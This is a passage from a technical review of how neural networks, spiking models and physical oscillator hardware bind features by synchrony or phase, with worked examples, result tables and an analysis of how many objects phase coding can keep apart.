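| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | −4 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 8 |

The last score is higher only because the activity is stronger. Two neurons with a constant activity of 1 would also score 4 together, so a high score doesn't require oscillation. The full model can give recent steps more weight, but on ImageNet it learned to do so for only 3 of 8,196 pairs.

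The model uses the scores for a selection of pairs as its representation, both to produce its answer and to direct attention to parts of the image. Darlow and colleagues first tried using the neurons' activities at a single moment, but the oscillations made the model unstable. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes the scores as a state that changes smoothly over time.

The Continuous Thought Machine classified 72.5 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, somewhat fewer than WONN. It relies on a large convolutional network to extract features first, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the correlations contribute. Darlow and colleagues were not aiming for the best accuracy.

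Training can shape each pair's score in the Continuous Thought Machine in whatever way helps with the task, so a high score has no fixed meaning, unlike a shared phase in a network that binds by synchrony. The scores could in principle record which features belong together, but training the model to classify a photograph with a single label does little to encourage this.

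## Can spiking networks bind features by firing together?

Most of the networks described so far treat phase as a number that a program stores and updates. The units of a spiking network instead communicate by brief pulses called spikes, so units that represent features of the same object can be linked by firing at the same time. Spiking networks have learned to group the pixels of simple shapes in this way. Researchers have rarely tested whether these networks can bind different kinds of features, such as shape and location.

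### How a unit detects coincidence

The standard spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes raise its voltage, which leaks back towards a resting value between them:

τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + RI

V is the voltage, V₀ is its resting value, I is the input current and R is the unit's electrical resistance. The time constant τ sets the speed of the leak. After a time τ, about 37 per cent of a rise in voltage remains. When V reaches a threshold, the unit fires and V drops. The unit then cannot fire again for a short refractory period.

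Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, use a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a resting value of −74 millivolts and a threshold of −53, so a unit at rest needs a rise of 21 millivolts to fire. In a simplified case where each incoming spike adds 12 millivolts at once, one spike is not enough. If a second arrives 2 milliseconds later, 10.9 millivolts of the first rise remain, so the total reaches 22.9 and the unit fires. If the second arrives 15 milliseconds later, only 5.7 remain, so the total is 17.7 and the unit does not fire. The longest gap that still makes the unit fire is just under 6 milliseconds.

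The leak has to be fast compared with the rhythm. If two inputs alternate every 12.5 milliseconds, as two objects would at 40 cycles per second, the voltage left over from each spike builds up and this unit fires on the third. With a shorter time constant of 10 milliseconds, alternating inputs never raise the voltage more than 17 millivolts above rest, so the unit does not fire, but it still fires when both inputs arrive together.

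The Complex AutoEncoder uses a formula, the gate, to reduce the influence of inputs that are out of phase. An integrate-and-fire unit does not need this formula because its leak and threshold make it respond to timing directly. If "red" and "circle" fire together, a later unit connected to both will fire, and no other part of the system has to read out their phases.

Phases can also be converted into spikes. Frady and Sommer (2019), in *Robust Computation with Rhythmic Spike Patterns*, turned a complex-valued memory network into simulated integrate-and-fire neurons, with each phase becoming a firing time within a cycle. The network's task was to retrieve stored patterns. When they started the complex-valued version from a mixture of three patterns, it settled on one, whereas binding requires keeping all three and telling them apart. Ahmadvand, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Unified Complex-valued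 Neural Network*, describe a unit that fires whenever its phase completes a cycle and whose magnitude sets the size of the spike. They tested it on tracking an object and predicting a chaotic system, neither of which requires binding.

### Shapes that take turns

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Dance of SNN and ANN*, built a network called DASBE from a layer of spiking neurons and an autoencoder. The layer has one neuron for each pixel of a black-and-white image. They first trained the autoencoder to remove noise from images of single objects, so it learned what one object looks like. They then ran this loop on images of several objects:

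1. Each neuron on a white pixel fires at random, with a probability that depends on feedback the autoencoder produced 20 to 60 steps earlier. The feedback is random at first. Neurons on black pixels never fire.
2. A neuron that has fired enters a refractory period of up to 15 steps.
3. The autoencoder receives only the spikes from the last few steps. If most of them happen to come from one object, it reconstructs that object.
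4. The reconstruction returns as feedback after the delay. It makes the neurons for that object likely to fire together and the others unlikely to fire with them.

The refractory period stops an object from firing again immediately, which leaves the next few steps free for another. The objects settle into a sequence that repeats with each delay. Zheng and colleagues call the short window in step 3 a coincidence detector, although their neurons, unlike integrate-and-fire units, don't build up voltage over time. Timing matters because the autoencoder receives spikes together only if they fall in the same window.

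Zheng and colleagues scored the groups with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much the found groups reveal about the true ones. It uses the same scale as the ARI, here out of 100. They also tested a version without spikes and one with fixed connections between neurons in place of the trained autoencoder:

| Images | DASBE | Without spikes | Without the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
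| Bars | 96.5 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Simple shapes | 90.2 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Squares made of separate corners | 80.6 | 54.2 | 28.5 |
| Several handwritten digits | 55.5 | 43.0 | 23.0 |
| A digit with a shape | 53.3 | 38.3 | 12.9 |

DASBE needed both its spikes and its autoencoder. Without spikes, the autoencoder tends to settle on one object and leave out the rest. Fixed connections fail when objects overlap or have disconnected parts. DASBE was far from reliable on digits, where the spikes helped much less than they did on bars.

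The groups differed in timing. On simple shapes, a measure of synchrony within groups rose from 0.2 to 0.9 as the network ran, while a similar measure based on firing rates stayed near zero.

Zheng and colleagues also went beyond grouping pixels, in an experiment that came closer to the four-unit problem of the red circle and the blue square. They made the autoencoder's hidden layer spike too, and found that some hidden units responded to a particular shape in any position, while others responded to a particular position whatever the shape. Once the network settled, the units for an object's shape and position fired in synchrony with its pixels. This is feature binding in the full sense, but they demonstrated it with examples rather than a score, and they used labels to make the hidden units separate shape from position.

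### Learning from several objects at once

DASBE's autoencoder had the advantage of training on one object at a time. *GUST* (Zheng, Lin and Zhao, 2023) removed this advantage by training the whole loop on noisy images that each contained several squares and triangles. The training error is the difference between the clean image and the autoencoder's average output over the last ten steps, so it contains no information about separate objects or timing.

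Spikes are all or nothing, so they cause the same training difficulty as in LEGION. GUST solves this with a surrogate gradient, which treats the sudden jump as a slope during training while the network still fires normally. The feedback delay also helps, because in a 100-step run with a delay of 10 steps, an error travels back through about 10 rounds of feedback instead of 100.

The network learned to separate objects in two stages. At first its spikes were random and sparse, so the autoencoder received a few scattered pixels at a time. It could not infer whole shapes from these, but it could learn to predict a region. Feedback to one region made the neurons there fire together, and since neurons on black pixels can't fire, the active neurons roughly matched one shape. The autoencoder then began to receive single shapes and learned their outlines. By the end of training, its error in reconstructing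 one shape was about a tenth of its error on three shapes together.

The supplement to *GUST* gives the AMI for each combination of training and test images, here out of 100:

| Trained on | Two shapes in test | Three shapes | Four shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| Three shapes | 64 | 68 | 73 |
| Four shapes | 50 | 57 | 59 |

GUST therefore handled more objects than it was trained on, although it performed worse when trained on crowded images. The slight rise from left to right probably reflects how AMI treats groups of unequal size. An older method that combines a denoising autoencoder with clustering scored 30 to 34. Slot Attention scored 3 to 32, but its designers had tested it on colour images, and Zheng and colleagues had to shrink it for these small black-and-white ones.

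GUST's scores count the background as a group, so they are not directly comparable with DASBE's. To find the groups, Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between two neurons' spike trains as the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Adding or deleting a spike counts as 1, and moving it counts as a third for each time step. Two spikes one step apart therefore have a distance of a third. For spikes nine steps apart, moving one would count as 3, but deleting it and adding another counts as only 2, so the distance is 2. The clustering depends on precise timing, but it must also be given the number of objects.

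The supplement adds a few examples with coloured shapes, digits and moving objects, but gives no scores for them. GUST takes about ten steps to represent a whole scene, because it distinguishes objects by when their neurons fire. The examples with moving shapes show that the representation lags behind an object that moves during those steps.

### Binding neurons and delays

In GUST, every feedback signal takes the same time to arrive. But in the brain, the delay between two neurons can range from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, so spikes sent together may arrive at different times. Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues point out in *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* (2018) that varied delays degrade synchrony in simulations. The neuroscientist Simon Stringer and colleagues at Oxford propose that the brain uses the delays instead.

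One proposal relies on polychronization, in which a group of neurons fires in a repeating sequence with fixed time gaps. Suppose one neuron responds to a vertical bar and another to the letter T, and both send spikes to a third, the binding neuron. A spike takes 3 milliseconds to travel from the bar neuron to the T neuron, 3 from the T neuron to the binding neuron, and 6 from the bar neuron directly to the binding neuron. If the bar neuron fires at time 0 and helps to make the T neuron fire at 3 milliseconds, both of their spikes reach the binding neuron at 6 milliseconds. Because the spikes arrive together, the binding neuron fires, which signals that the bar is part of the T.

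If the display also contains an L, the neuron for the L is active too. But the T's bar isn't driving the L neuron, so spikes from the bar neuron and the L neuron should reach the binding neuron for that pair at different times and leave it silent, apart from chance coincidences. The bar neuron and the T neuron never fire together, but their spikes must be timed precisely enough to reach their own binding neuron simultaneously.

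In *The emergence of polychronization and feature binding in a spiking neural network*, Eguchi, Isbister and colleagues (2018) found that such circuits can develop through learning. A connection grew stronger if its spike arrived just before the receiving neuron fired, and weaker if it arrived just after. Pairs of neurons had several connections with different delays, so learning could strengthen the ones with useful timing. Repeating sequences of spikes emerged even though the input spikes were randomly timed.

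This was weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Isbister and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of each spike decayed with a time constant of 150 milliseconds. In the earlier example, a leak that slow would let spikes 15 milliseconds apart fire the unit, just as spikes 2 milliseconds apart did. The network was also trained on only three shapes and was never shown several objects at once.

Gardner, Stringer and colleagues reduced this time constant to 2 milliseconds and used larger sets of shapes. In one kind of set, each shape has four sides that can curve inwards or outwards, giving 16 shapes but only eight distinct sides. Such sets encourage neurons to learn parts instead of whole shapes. Binding circuits formed again, despite random timing in the input. But Gardner and colleagues still left out scenes with several objects, so nobody has yet shown that binding neurons solve the superposition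 catastrophe.

Binding neurons also lack one of synchrony's main advantages, which is avoiding the need for many combination units. Each binding neuron represents a particular part in a particular whole, so the network needs many of them too. Isbister and colleagues describe the scheme as hard-wired because it represents relations the network has already encountered, and they leave open how it would handle new ones. However, it can represent a hierarchy, such as a bar in a T in the word CAT, which is difficult if each object has just one phase.

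### An oscillator for every spiking neuron

Dan and Wu (2026), in *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism*, also use delays but keep the oscillators. Their S²-Net pairs every spiking neuron with an oscillator that follows a version of the Kuramoto model. The pull from oscillator j on oscillator i is proportional to sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − α). With a lag α of 30 degrees, the pull is zero when j is 30 degrees ahead of i, rather than when their phases match. The network estimates the lags from recent spikes.

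Each oscillator opens and closes a gate on its neuron, based on the oscillator's phase a short time earlier. The gate, g, varies between 0 and 1, and the neuron's new voltage is (1 − g) times the old one plus g times the voltage it would have reached without the gate. Suppose the old voltage is 0.4, the voltage without the gate would be 1.2 and the threshold is 1. With the gate fully open (g = 1), the neuron reaches 1.2 and fires. With g at 0.25, it reaches only 0.6 and does not fire. Neurons whose oscillators have opposite phases therefore tend to fire in turn.

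Dan and Wu tested object binding on two artificial scenes. One had two separate squares, which came to fire alternately. The other had a small square inside a ring. A wave travelled around the ring and linked its parts, and the square fired in the wave's troughs. Synchrony within objects approached its maximum, and overlap between objects approached zero. However, one object in each scene had a brightness of 1 and the other 0.5, and the couplings used this difference to separate their firing. As with LEGION on photographs, the network relied heavily on the brightness rule to find the objects.

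S²-Net's other tasks show little about binding. It used brain scans to identify which of seven tasks people were doing, with 97.0 per cent accuracy, against 95.8 for the best competing spiking network. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time in scrambled order, it scored 96.9 per cent against 96.7. Each image contains a single digit, so this task tests memory over time, although Dan and Wu describe the result as evidence of temporal binding.

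### From simulation to neuromorphic chips

All the binding results in this section come from simulations rather than neuromorphic chips, which are processors designed to run spiking networks efficiently. Zheng and colleagues ran GUST on ordinary graphics cards, and Gardner and colleagues used Brian2, a program for simulating spiking neurons. Two of DASBE's designers, Rong Zhao and Luping Shi, had also helped develop Tianjic, a chip that runs both spiking and ordinary networks. Tianjic would suit DASBE's mixed design, but DASBE's published scores don't come from the chip.

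Digital neuromorphic chips calculate each neuron's state, unlike hardware built from physically coupled oscillators. Intel's Loihi updates its neurons in discrete steps, and each step starts only after all the cores have finished the previous one, so steps can vary in duration. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, usually updates its neurons once per millisecond of real time. It sends each spike as a small packet that identifies the neuron but has no time stamp, so the packet's arrival time is used as the spike time. Both chips can delay a spike by a set number of steps.

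A chip's time step limits how finely it can separate phases. At 40 cycles per second, steps of 1 millisecond divide the cycle into 25 positions, 14.4 degrees apart. GUST already works in whole steps, with about ten to a cycle, so 25 positions would be enough for it. Gardner and colleagues' simulation uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and rounding its delays to whole milliseconds could blur the coincidences that binding neurons depend on.

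## Can hardware made of physical oscillators bind features?

A physical oscillator produces its own rhythm, so no program has to calculate its phase. One chip has used such oscillators to separate shapes in a black-and-white image, and three magnetic oscillators have recognised short sequences of events by locking together. The closest attempt to match each colour to its shape was a simulation that left out the last step.

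### Calculating an oscillation or building one

LEGION is slow on an ordinary computer because the program has to solve differential equations for every pixel in many small steps. Digital neuromorphic chips also calculate the states of their units. An analog circuit can instead produce the oscillation physically, as a voltage that rises and falls. Cosp and Madrenas built a version of LEGION this way in *A Microelectronic Implementation of a Bioinspired Analog Matrix for Object Segmentation* (2001), with a 16-by-16 grid of oscillators on one chip.

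One hardware version of LEGION uses a capacitor and a switch in each oscillator. The capacitor charges while the switch is on and discharges while it is off, and the capacitor's voltage determines when the switch flips. The switch corresponds to LEGION's fast variable x and the capacitor to its slow variable y. Electric currents take the place of LEGION's excitation between neighbours and its global inhibition. The circuit doesn't copy LEGION's equations because doing so might take too much space and power.

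When the chip received an image of an arrow, a square and a cross, the arrow's oscillators were active at 1 microsecond, the square's at 8, the cross's at 13 and the background's at 18. The inhibitor switches on once for each group, so dividing its frequency by a single oscillator's gives the number of groups.

This working chip separated objects by timing, but its grouping rule was very simple. It linked neighbouring pixels only if both were black or both were white. It also had no second feature, such as colour, to attach to each shape.

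### How devices couple, tune and lock

*Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) lists physical oscillators based on ordinary electronics, superconductors, magnets, lasers and tiny vibrating structures. The magnetic type, called spintronic oscillators, can influence one another through magnetic fields, electrical connections or spin waves, which are ripples in a material's magnetisation (Kumar, Litvinenko and colleagues, 2023, *Mutual synchronization in spin torque and spin Hall nano-oscillators*).

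Romera, Talatchian and colleagues (2022) connected their oscillators electrically in *Binding events through the mutual synchronization of spintronic nano-neurons*. Each oscillator is a stack of thin layers about 375 nanometres across. A steady current makes a magnetic whirl in one layer circle the centre between 150 and 450 million times per second. The stack's electrical resistance rises and falls with this motion, which turns the steady current into an oscillating voltage. An input can control the oscillator's frequency by changing the current.

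Wires a few millimetres long carry each oscillator's signal to the others. If the oscillators' frequencies are far apart, a measurement of the combined signal shows three separate peaks. If the frequencies are within about 5 MHz (5 million cycles per second) of one another, the oscillators lock and the peaks merge into one.

Locking also raises the total power, because waves with matching phases reinforce one another. In one run, the locked oscillators emitted 0.743 microwatts, compared with 0.43 microwatts for the same oscillators disconnected. Three equal waves in perfect phase would carry three times the power of three unrelated ones, so the measured increase of 1.7 times was well short of the maximum.

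### Three magnetic oscillators and four cheeses

Romera and colleagues used this locking to recognise temporal patterns. In their invented task, a mouse encounters one of four cheeses, and three neurons in its brain each fire once. The gaps between the spikes depend on the type of cheese and vary slightly between pieces of the same type. For the spike times, they used rescaled measurements of spoken vowels, with ten examples for each cheese.

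The network follows a scheme by John Hopfield and Carlos Brody. Each spike starts a slow, steady change in the current through one oscillator. Romera and colleagues set the starting currents and the rates of change so that one particular set of gaps brings all three oscillators to a locking point together. These were the settings for a typical piece of Cheddar:

| Oscillator | Starting current | Change begins at | Change per second | Current at 760 seconds |
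|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 mA | 0 s | +0.0025 mA | 6.8 mA |
| 2 | 7.51 mA | 412 s | −0.00375 mA | 6.2 mA |
| 3 | 5.15 mA | 308 s | +0.001875 mA | 6.0 mA |

The oscillators lock at the currents in the last column. Another cheese has different gaps, so the oscillators reach these currents at different times and don't lock. The currents don't have to match their target values exactly. For one piece of Cheddar, with spikes at 392 and 315 seconds, the currents never quite reached those values, but the oscillators still locked after 744 seconds.

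The network counted the three events as bound if the oscillators had the same frequency and their total power passed 0.608 microwatts. Romera and colleagues retuned the same three oscillators for each cheese and presented all 40 sequences each time. The table gives the number of sequences, out of ten, that the network accepted:

| Tuned to detect | Cheddar | Stilton | Brie | Cheshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
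| Cheddar | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stilton | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brie | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Cheshire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The network was right in 151 of 160 cases, or 94 per cent, but even a network that rejected every sequence would score 75 per cent. A perceptron, a very simple artificial neuron, scored 93.3 per cent on the same data, and a simulation of three identical oscillators without noise scored 96 per cent. Romera and colleagues seem to have tuned the network on the same 40 sequences they used to test it. If so, the score doesn't measure how well it would handle new ones.

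The experiment showed that real devices can use mutual synchronization to compute. *Spintronics for neuromorphic computing* (2020) describes four similar oscillators that had already been trained to classify spoken vowels, but those locked to strong signals from outside sources. Romera and colleagues' oscillators locked to one another through the weak signals they exchanged.

The network received only one sequence at a time, however, so it didn't have to solve the superposition catastrophe. Its locked state meant "this is Cheddar", which makes that state closer to a combination unit than to a phase tag. To bind by synchrony, a network would have to keep one group of oscillators locked for the Cheddar and another locked at a different phase for a Brie presented at the same time.

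### A red circle and a blue cross, in simulation

Jadaun, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive cognition implemented with a context-aware and flexible neuron*, chose a task much closer to the red circle and blue square problem, but they only simulated their devices. Each of their artificial neurons contains five skyrmions, tiny magnetic whirls that oscillate in a changing magnetic field. A control current can move some of the skyrmions, which changes the frequencies at which the neuron responds most strongly.

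Their network has ten of these neurons, one for colour and nine for shape. It receives a red circle and, 100 nanoseconds later, a blue cross. Between the two, a control signal rearranges the skyrmions in all ten neurons, so the network represents the red circle mainly at 1.22 GHz (billion cycles per second) but responds to the blue cross more strongly at 1.85 GHz than at 1.22. The colour and shape of each object are therefore tagged by a shared frequency instead of a shared phase.

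This is weak evidence of binding, even for a simulation. The two objects never appear together, so their arrival times already separate them. The control signal would give the same frequency to any two features that arrived together. Jadaun and colleagues say synchronization could then combine the matching features, but they didn't simulate that step and gave no accuracy score. Building the network would also require a new material, since skyrmions in the material they modelled typically exist only at about 87°C or above.

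### Getting trained settings into hardware

Romera and colleagues adjusted a few currents by trial and error, which would be impractical for a large network. A common alternative is to train a simulated copy of the hardware and transfer its settings. Carvalho and colleagues did this for a four-unit version of the harmonic oscillator network that they built on an analog computer. The computer's voltages follow the oscillators' equations continuously, not in discrete steps.

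Carvalho and colleagues tested an analog circuit on recognising handwritten digits, each of which took six seconds to present. The circuit's voltages usually matched the simulation well, but a readout trained on the simulation gave the same answer for both on only 28 per cent of the digits. It had relied on differences too small for the circuit to reproduce. A new readout trained on the circuit's own voltages restored the accuracy to the simulation's level, so the circuit had kept the information needed to recognise the digits. The experiment used a physical device, but recognising one digit at a time doesn't require binding.

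Equilibrium propagation, another training method, makes the oscillators do much of the work. Rageau and Grollier (2025), in *Training and synchronizing oscillator networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, tested it in simulation:

1. The network receives an image and settles into a stable set of phases.
2. A weak extra coupling pulls the output oscillators towards the correct answer, and the network settles again.
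3. Each coupling changes in proportion to the cosine of the phase difference after the pull, minus the cosine before it.

If two oscillators are 60 degrees apart before the pull and 50 degrees apart after, the cosine of their phase difference rises from 0.50 to 0.64, so their coupling increases and draws them closer next time. The rule updates each coupling using only the phases of the two oscillators it connects, so it is easier to build into hardware than standard training, which has to send error signals back through the whole network.

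The trained network recognised 97.8 per cent of handwritten digits when all the oscillators had the same natural frequency, and 96 to 97 per cent when the frequencies varied by 5 to 10 per cent. Training also made more of the oscillators lock. This tolerance of variation is encouraging for real devices, which are never identical, but the task was again classification. Nobody appears to have used the method to train physical oscillators to separate objects.

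### Storing patterns and computing attention

Most research on oscillator hardware is aimed at tasks other than binding. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti's review covers optimization, memory and attention, but not binding. Optimization is the closest to binding, because positive and negative couplings sort the oscillators into groups. But in optimization the couplings come from the problem, whereas a binding network has to compute them from the image.

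In memory networks, phase usually represents a pixel's brightness. *Hardware Implementation of Ring Oscillator Networks Coupled by BEOL Integrated ReRAM* (2025) describes a working circuit of four oscillators whose couplings are stored in a memory chip. The circuit retrieved horizontal, vertical and diagonal patterns. An oscillator in phase with a reference represented a white pixel, and one 180 degrees out of phase represented a black pixel.

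In *Learning rules for complex-valued patterns in networks of oscillators*, Sbravati and Todri-Sanial (2026) extended this idea to shades of grey, using phases between 0 and 180 degrees. In their simulations, networks of up to 1,764 oscillators recovered letters of the alphabet from noisy versions. The researchers assumed all the oscillators had the same natural frequency. Neither network binds features, because two separate white shapes would have the same phase.

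Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, designed oscillators that could calculate a transformer's attention weights. Each oscillator settles at a phase determined by a set of fixed reference phases, and its distance from each reference gives a weight. The design recognised spoken keywords about as well as ordinary attention in software tests, but Pasqualetti and Guo did not build the hardware. The oscillators don't act on one another, so they can't form groups by mutual synchronization.

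### Why larger binding networks are difficult

Synchronizing many devices is no longer the main obstacle. In 2023, *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* reported that chains of up to 21 spintronic oscillators synchronized robustly, while longer chains, of up to 50, tended to break up into partly synchronized groups. *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators* (Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2025) reported synchronizing 105,000. Placing the oscillators only 24 nanometres apart strengthened their coupling. The team also reduced the build-up of heat, which makes frequencies drift apart.

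For binding, however, 105,000 oscillators in a single group would represent only one object. The array had no way to send a different input to each oscillator or to divide them into groups, and its designers didn't test it on a computing task.

The negative couplings that keep groups apart can be hard to build. Pasqualetti and Guo point out that simple components such as resistors provide only positive couplings, and Carvalho and colleagues' circuit couldn't provide negative couplings between its units. Cosp and Madrenas avoided the problem by using a global inhibitor.

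The couplings also have to change with the image. Romera and colleagues changed their oscillators' frequencies, while the coupling came from a signal that all three shared. *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons* (2026) describes one of the few built devices with an adjustable coupling, in which a transistor connects two oscillators on a chip. This network is small even for vanadium dioxide devices. *Scalable 28nm IC implementation of coupled oscillator network featuring tunable topology* (2025) mentions an earlier vanadium dioxide network with nine oscillators.

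Differences between devices make locking harder. According to Rageau and Grollier, the frequencies of spintronic oscillators in a network can vary by 5 per cent. At 300 MHz that is 15 MHz, three times the range within which Romera and colleagues' oscillators locked. A separate current for each oscillator can correct this, but a large network would need many separate currents. Small differences can also help. Simulations of LEGION need added noise to stop separate objects from synchronizing by accident, but Cosp and Madrenas found that slight mismatches between the oscillators on their chip were enough to prevent this.

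Romera and colleagues estimate that an ordinary silicon oscillator takes up more than 3 by 3 micrometres, while a spintronic one could shrink below 0.1 by 0.1, or about a 900th of the area. They also expect that recognition could take tens of nanoseconds rather than the roughly 12 minutes it took for Cheddar. Cosp and Madrenas's chip was already fast, but reducing its power slowed the signals between oscillators, and with too little power the oscillators of a single object no longer synchronized.

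## How many objects can phase keep apart?

With moderate noise, phases on a circle can reliably label about three or four objects. Networks that use directions in a higher-dimensional space have separated ten objects, though only in very simple images. The limit can arise because the phases are too close together to tell apart, because interactions between units let separate groups merge, or because the readout misses groups that exist.

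### Dividing up a circle

Suppose k objects have evenly spaced phases, so neighbours are 360/k degrees apart. A readout assigns each feature to the object with the nearest phase. The boundary between two neighbours lies halfway between them, so a feature is assigned to the wrong object if noise moves its phase by more than 180/k degrees.

If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of σ degrees, the chance of an error is

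P(error) = 2[1 − Φ(180/(kσ))]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The 2 is there because the phase can move in either direction. With σ = 20, the formula gives these results:

| Objects | Distance to the boundary | Features in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 60° | 0.3% |
| 4 | 45° | 2.4% |
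| 5 | 36° | 7.2% |
| 7 | 25.7° | 20% |
| 10 | 18° | 37% |

These error rates are for single features, and a scene has many. With four objects of five features each, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 features is in the wrong group. With three such objects, the chance is 4 per cent.

The error rate depends only on k times σ, so halving the noise doubles the number of objects a network can hold at the same error rate. With an error rate of about 1 per cent, a network can hold three objects when σ is 20 degrees and seven when it is 10. A network could halve the noise by using four units for each feature and averaging their phases, if the units' errors are independent.

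### Fitting items into a brain rhythm

In a brain, the noise is an error in time, so its size in degrees depends on the length of the cycle. At 40 cycles per second, a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds is 72 degrees, and 21 per cent of features end up in the wrong group with only two objects. At 6 cycles per second, the same 5 milliseconds is 10.8 degrees, and only 1.7 per cent of features end up in the wrong group even with seven objects.

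In *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition*, Senoussi, Verbeke and Verguts (2022) express the limit as n < d/e, where n is the number of items, d is the length of the cycle and e is the time between items. Every item has to occur once before the first one repeats, so a 200-millisecond cycle with 30 milliseconds between items has room for six. There are limits to how far this number can be raised, because a longer cycle makes it harder for a later brain area to process the items together, and with too little time between items, noise would mix up neighbouring ones.

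SHRUTI, the reasoning network from 1989, has a similar limit, because each person or thing needs its own phase. If a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds and groups must fire at least 3 milliseconds apart, at most six people or things can take part in a chain of reasoning. The limit doesn't apply to roles, since a person who is both a recipient and an owner needs only one phase, or to stored facts, which SHRUTI keeps in its connections.

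In 1995, John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that the brain uses two rhythms to hold several items in short-term memory. Each item has its own cycle of a fast rhythm, gamma. A series of gamma cycles fits inside one cycle of a slower rhythm, theta, and repeats with every theta cycle. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* gives a capacity of four to eight items, with 10 to 30 milliseconds for each. Lisman and Idiart linked this to George Miller's estimate that people can hold seven items, plus or minus two, in short-term memory.

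The capacity is the gamma frequency divided by the theta frequency. For example, *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* calculates that a person with gamma at 42 cycles per second and theta at 7 should be able to hold six items. It also warns that the match with Miller's number could be a coincidence. This is a real concern because Lisman and Idiart's model, as described in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, puts gamma at 40 cycles per second and theta at 5 to 12, which allows anything from three to eight items.

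That range also covers the lower limit for visual working memory, which *On ways to overcome the magical capacity limit of working memory* puts at three to five items. Because a model with this range fits a capacity of either four or seven items, agreement with one of those numbers is not enough evidence for the model.

### Does phase cause the limit on human memory?

Changing the theta rhythm is a more direct test. If gamma stays at 42 cycles per second, slowing theta from 7 to 6 should make room for a seventh item. *Increase in short-term memory capacity induced by down-regulating individual theta frequency* reports that slowing people's theta rhythm with a weak alternating current increased their short-term memory capacity. This supports a link between theta and capacity, but it doesn't show that each item has its own gamma cycle.

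Single-neuron recordings show that phase carries information about items in a sequence. *Theta-phase dependent neuronal coding during sequence learning in human single neurons* reports recordings from people learning a fixed series of pictures. Spikes for three consecutive pictures occurred at different theta phases, and the phases became earlier as the series advanced.

Liebe, Niediek and colleagues (2025), in *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory*, recorded 1,420 neurons in 16 people with epilepsy who had to remember the order of four pictures for about 2.5 seconds. During the delay, the firing rates of neurons that responded to particular pictures didn't indicate a picture's position in the sequence, but the theta phase at which the most selective neurons fired did. But the order of the phases didn't match the order of the pictures, as Lisman's theory predicts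 it should. Artificial recurrent networks that learned a similar task also used different phases for different positions, and again the phases didn't follow the order of the sequence. Liebe and colleagues suggest that the order of the phases depends on the time between pictures and the frequency of the oscillation.

This result counts against Lisman and Idiart's account of order more than their account of capacity, because phases can keep four items apart in any order. But every sequence had four pictures, so the experiment couldn't show whether memory fails when there are more items than phases.

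The gamma cycles may be less regular than the model assumes. *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* found that they begin and end at different theta phases from one theta cycle to the next. Items could still stay apart if all the gamma cycles within a theta cycle shifted together, since binding needs only relative phase. But a later brain area that identified items by their exact theta phase would make mistakes.

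Memory might also be limited by items taking turns at a slower rate. *For whom the bell tolls* proposes that the brain reactivates items one after another every 100 to 300 milliseconds, compared with every 20 to 40 in Lisman and Idiart's model, and makes no claim about theta. The evidence therefore supports a role for timing in working memory, but it doesn't establish that a shortage of phases causes the limit of about four visual items.

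### When groups interfere or merge

Senoussi and colleagues argue that their limit applies to any agent that binds by time, biological or artificial. Artificial networks can have difficulty keeping even four objects apart, although most store phases as numbers with little of the noise found in neurons, which might be expected to let them fit many objects on a circle.

The Complex AutoEncoder separated three shapes perfectly but scored only 0.67 with four. To test whether the greater variety of shapes caused the drop, Löwe and colleagues trained the network on five kinds of shape but showed only two in each image, and it scored 0.97. The main difficulty was therefore the number of objects in each image. A network trained on images of two shapes scored only 0.76 on images of three, while one trained on images of three scored 0.96 on images of one to three.

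The gate may help explain this. When two inputs from one object agree in phase, the gate fully cancels an equally strong input from another object only if that input has the opposite phase. Two objects can have opposite phases, but three evenly spaced objects are 120 degrees apart, and four are 90 degrees from their neighbours. If each input has a magnitude of 1, the input from the other object adds 0.37 to the unit's magnitude at 120 degrees and 0.62 at 90, so interference grows with each extra object even without noise.

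Networks that push phases apart can still leave some objects almost indistinguishable, even when the phase circle has room to separate them. If the repulsion between equal groups depends on the sine of their phase difference, as in the Kuramoto model, three groups settle 120 degrees apart, but four can stay unevenly spaced, for example at 0, 10, 180 and 190 degrees. The pushes on the group at 0 degrees from the groups at 10 and 190 degrees then cancel exactly, and the same happens for the other three groups, so nothing widens the 10-degree gaps.

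In the working-memory network that Senoussi and colleagues used, two oscillating units attract each other and align if their peaks fall within a short "binding window", and repel each other otherwise. This keeps well-separated memories apart but merges memories whose peaks come too close. LEGION also reached the limit of its grouping before the limit of its readout, never forming more than five groups from nine letters.

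Stanić and colleagues grouped their test images by number of objects, from two to five in dSprites and from three to six in CLEVR, and found that the scores of their redesigned networks fell little as the number rose. Even with contrastive training, however, the overall score on CLEVR was only 0.54, so much of the error must have had causes other than the number of objects, such as objects with similar colours.

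### Why more dimensions help

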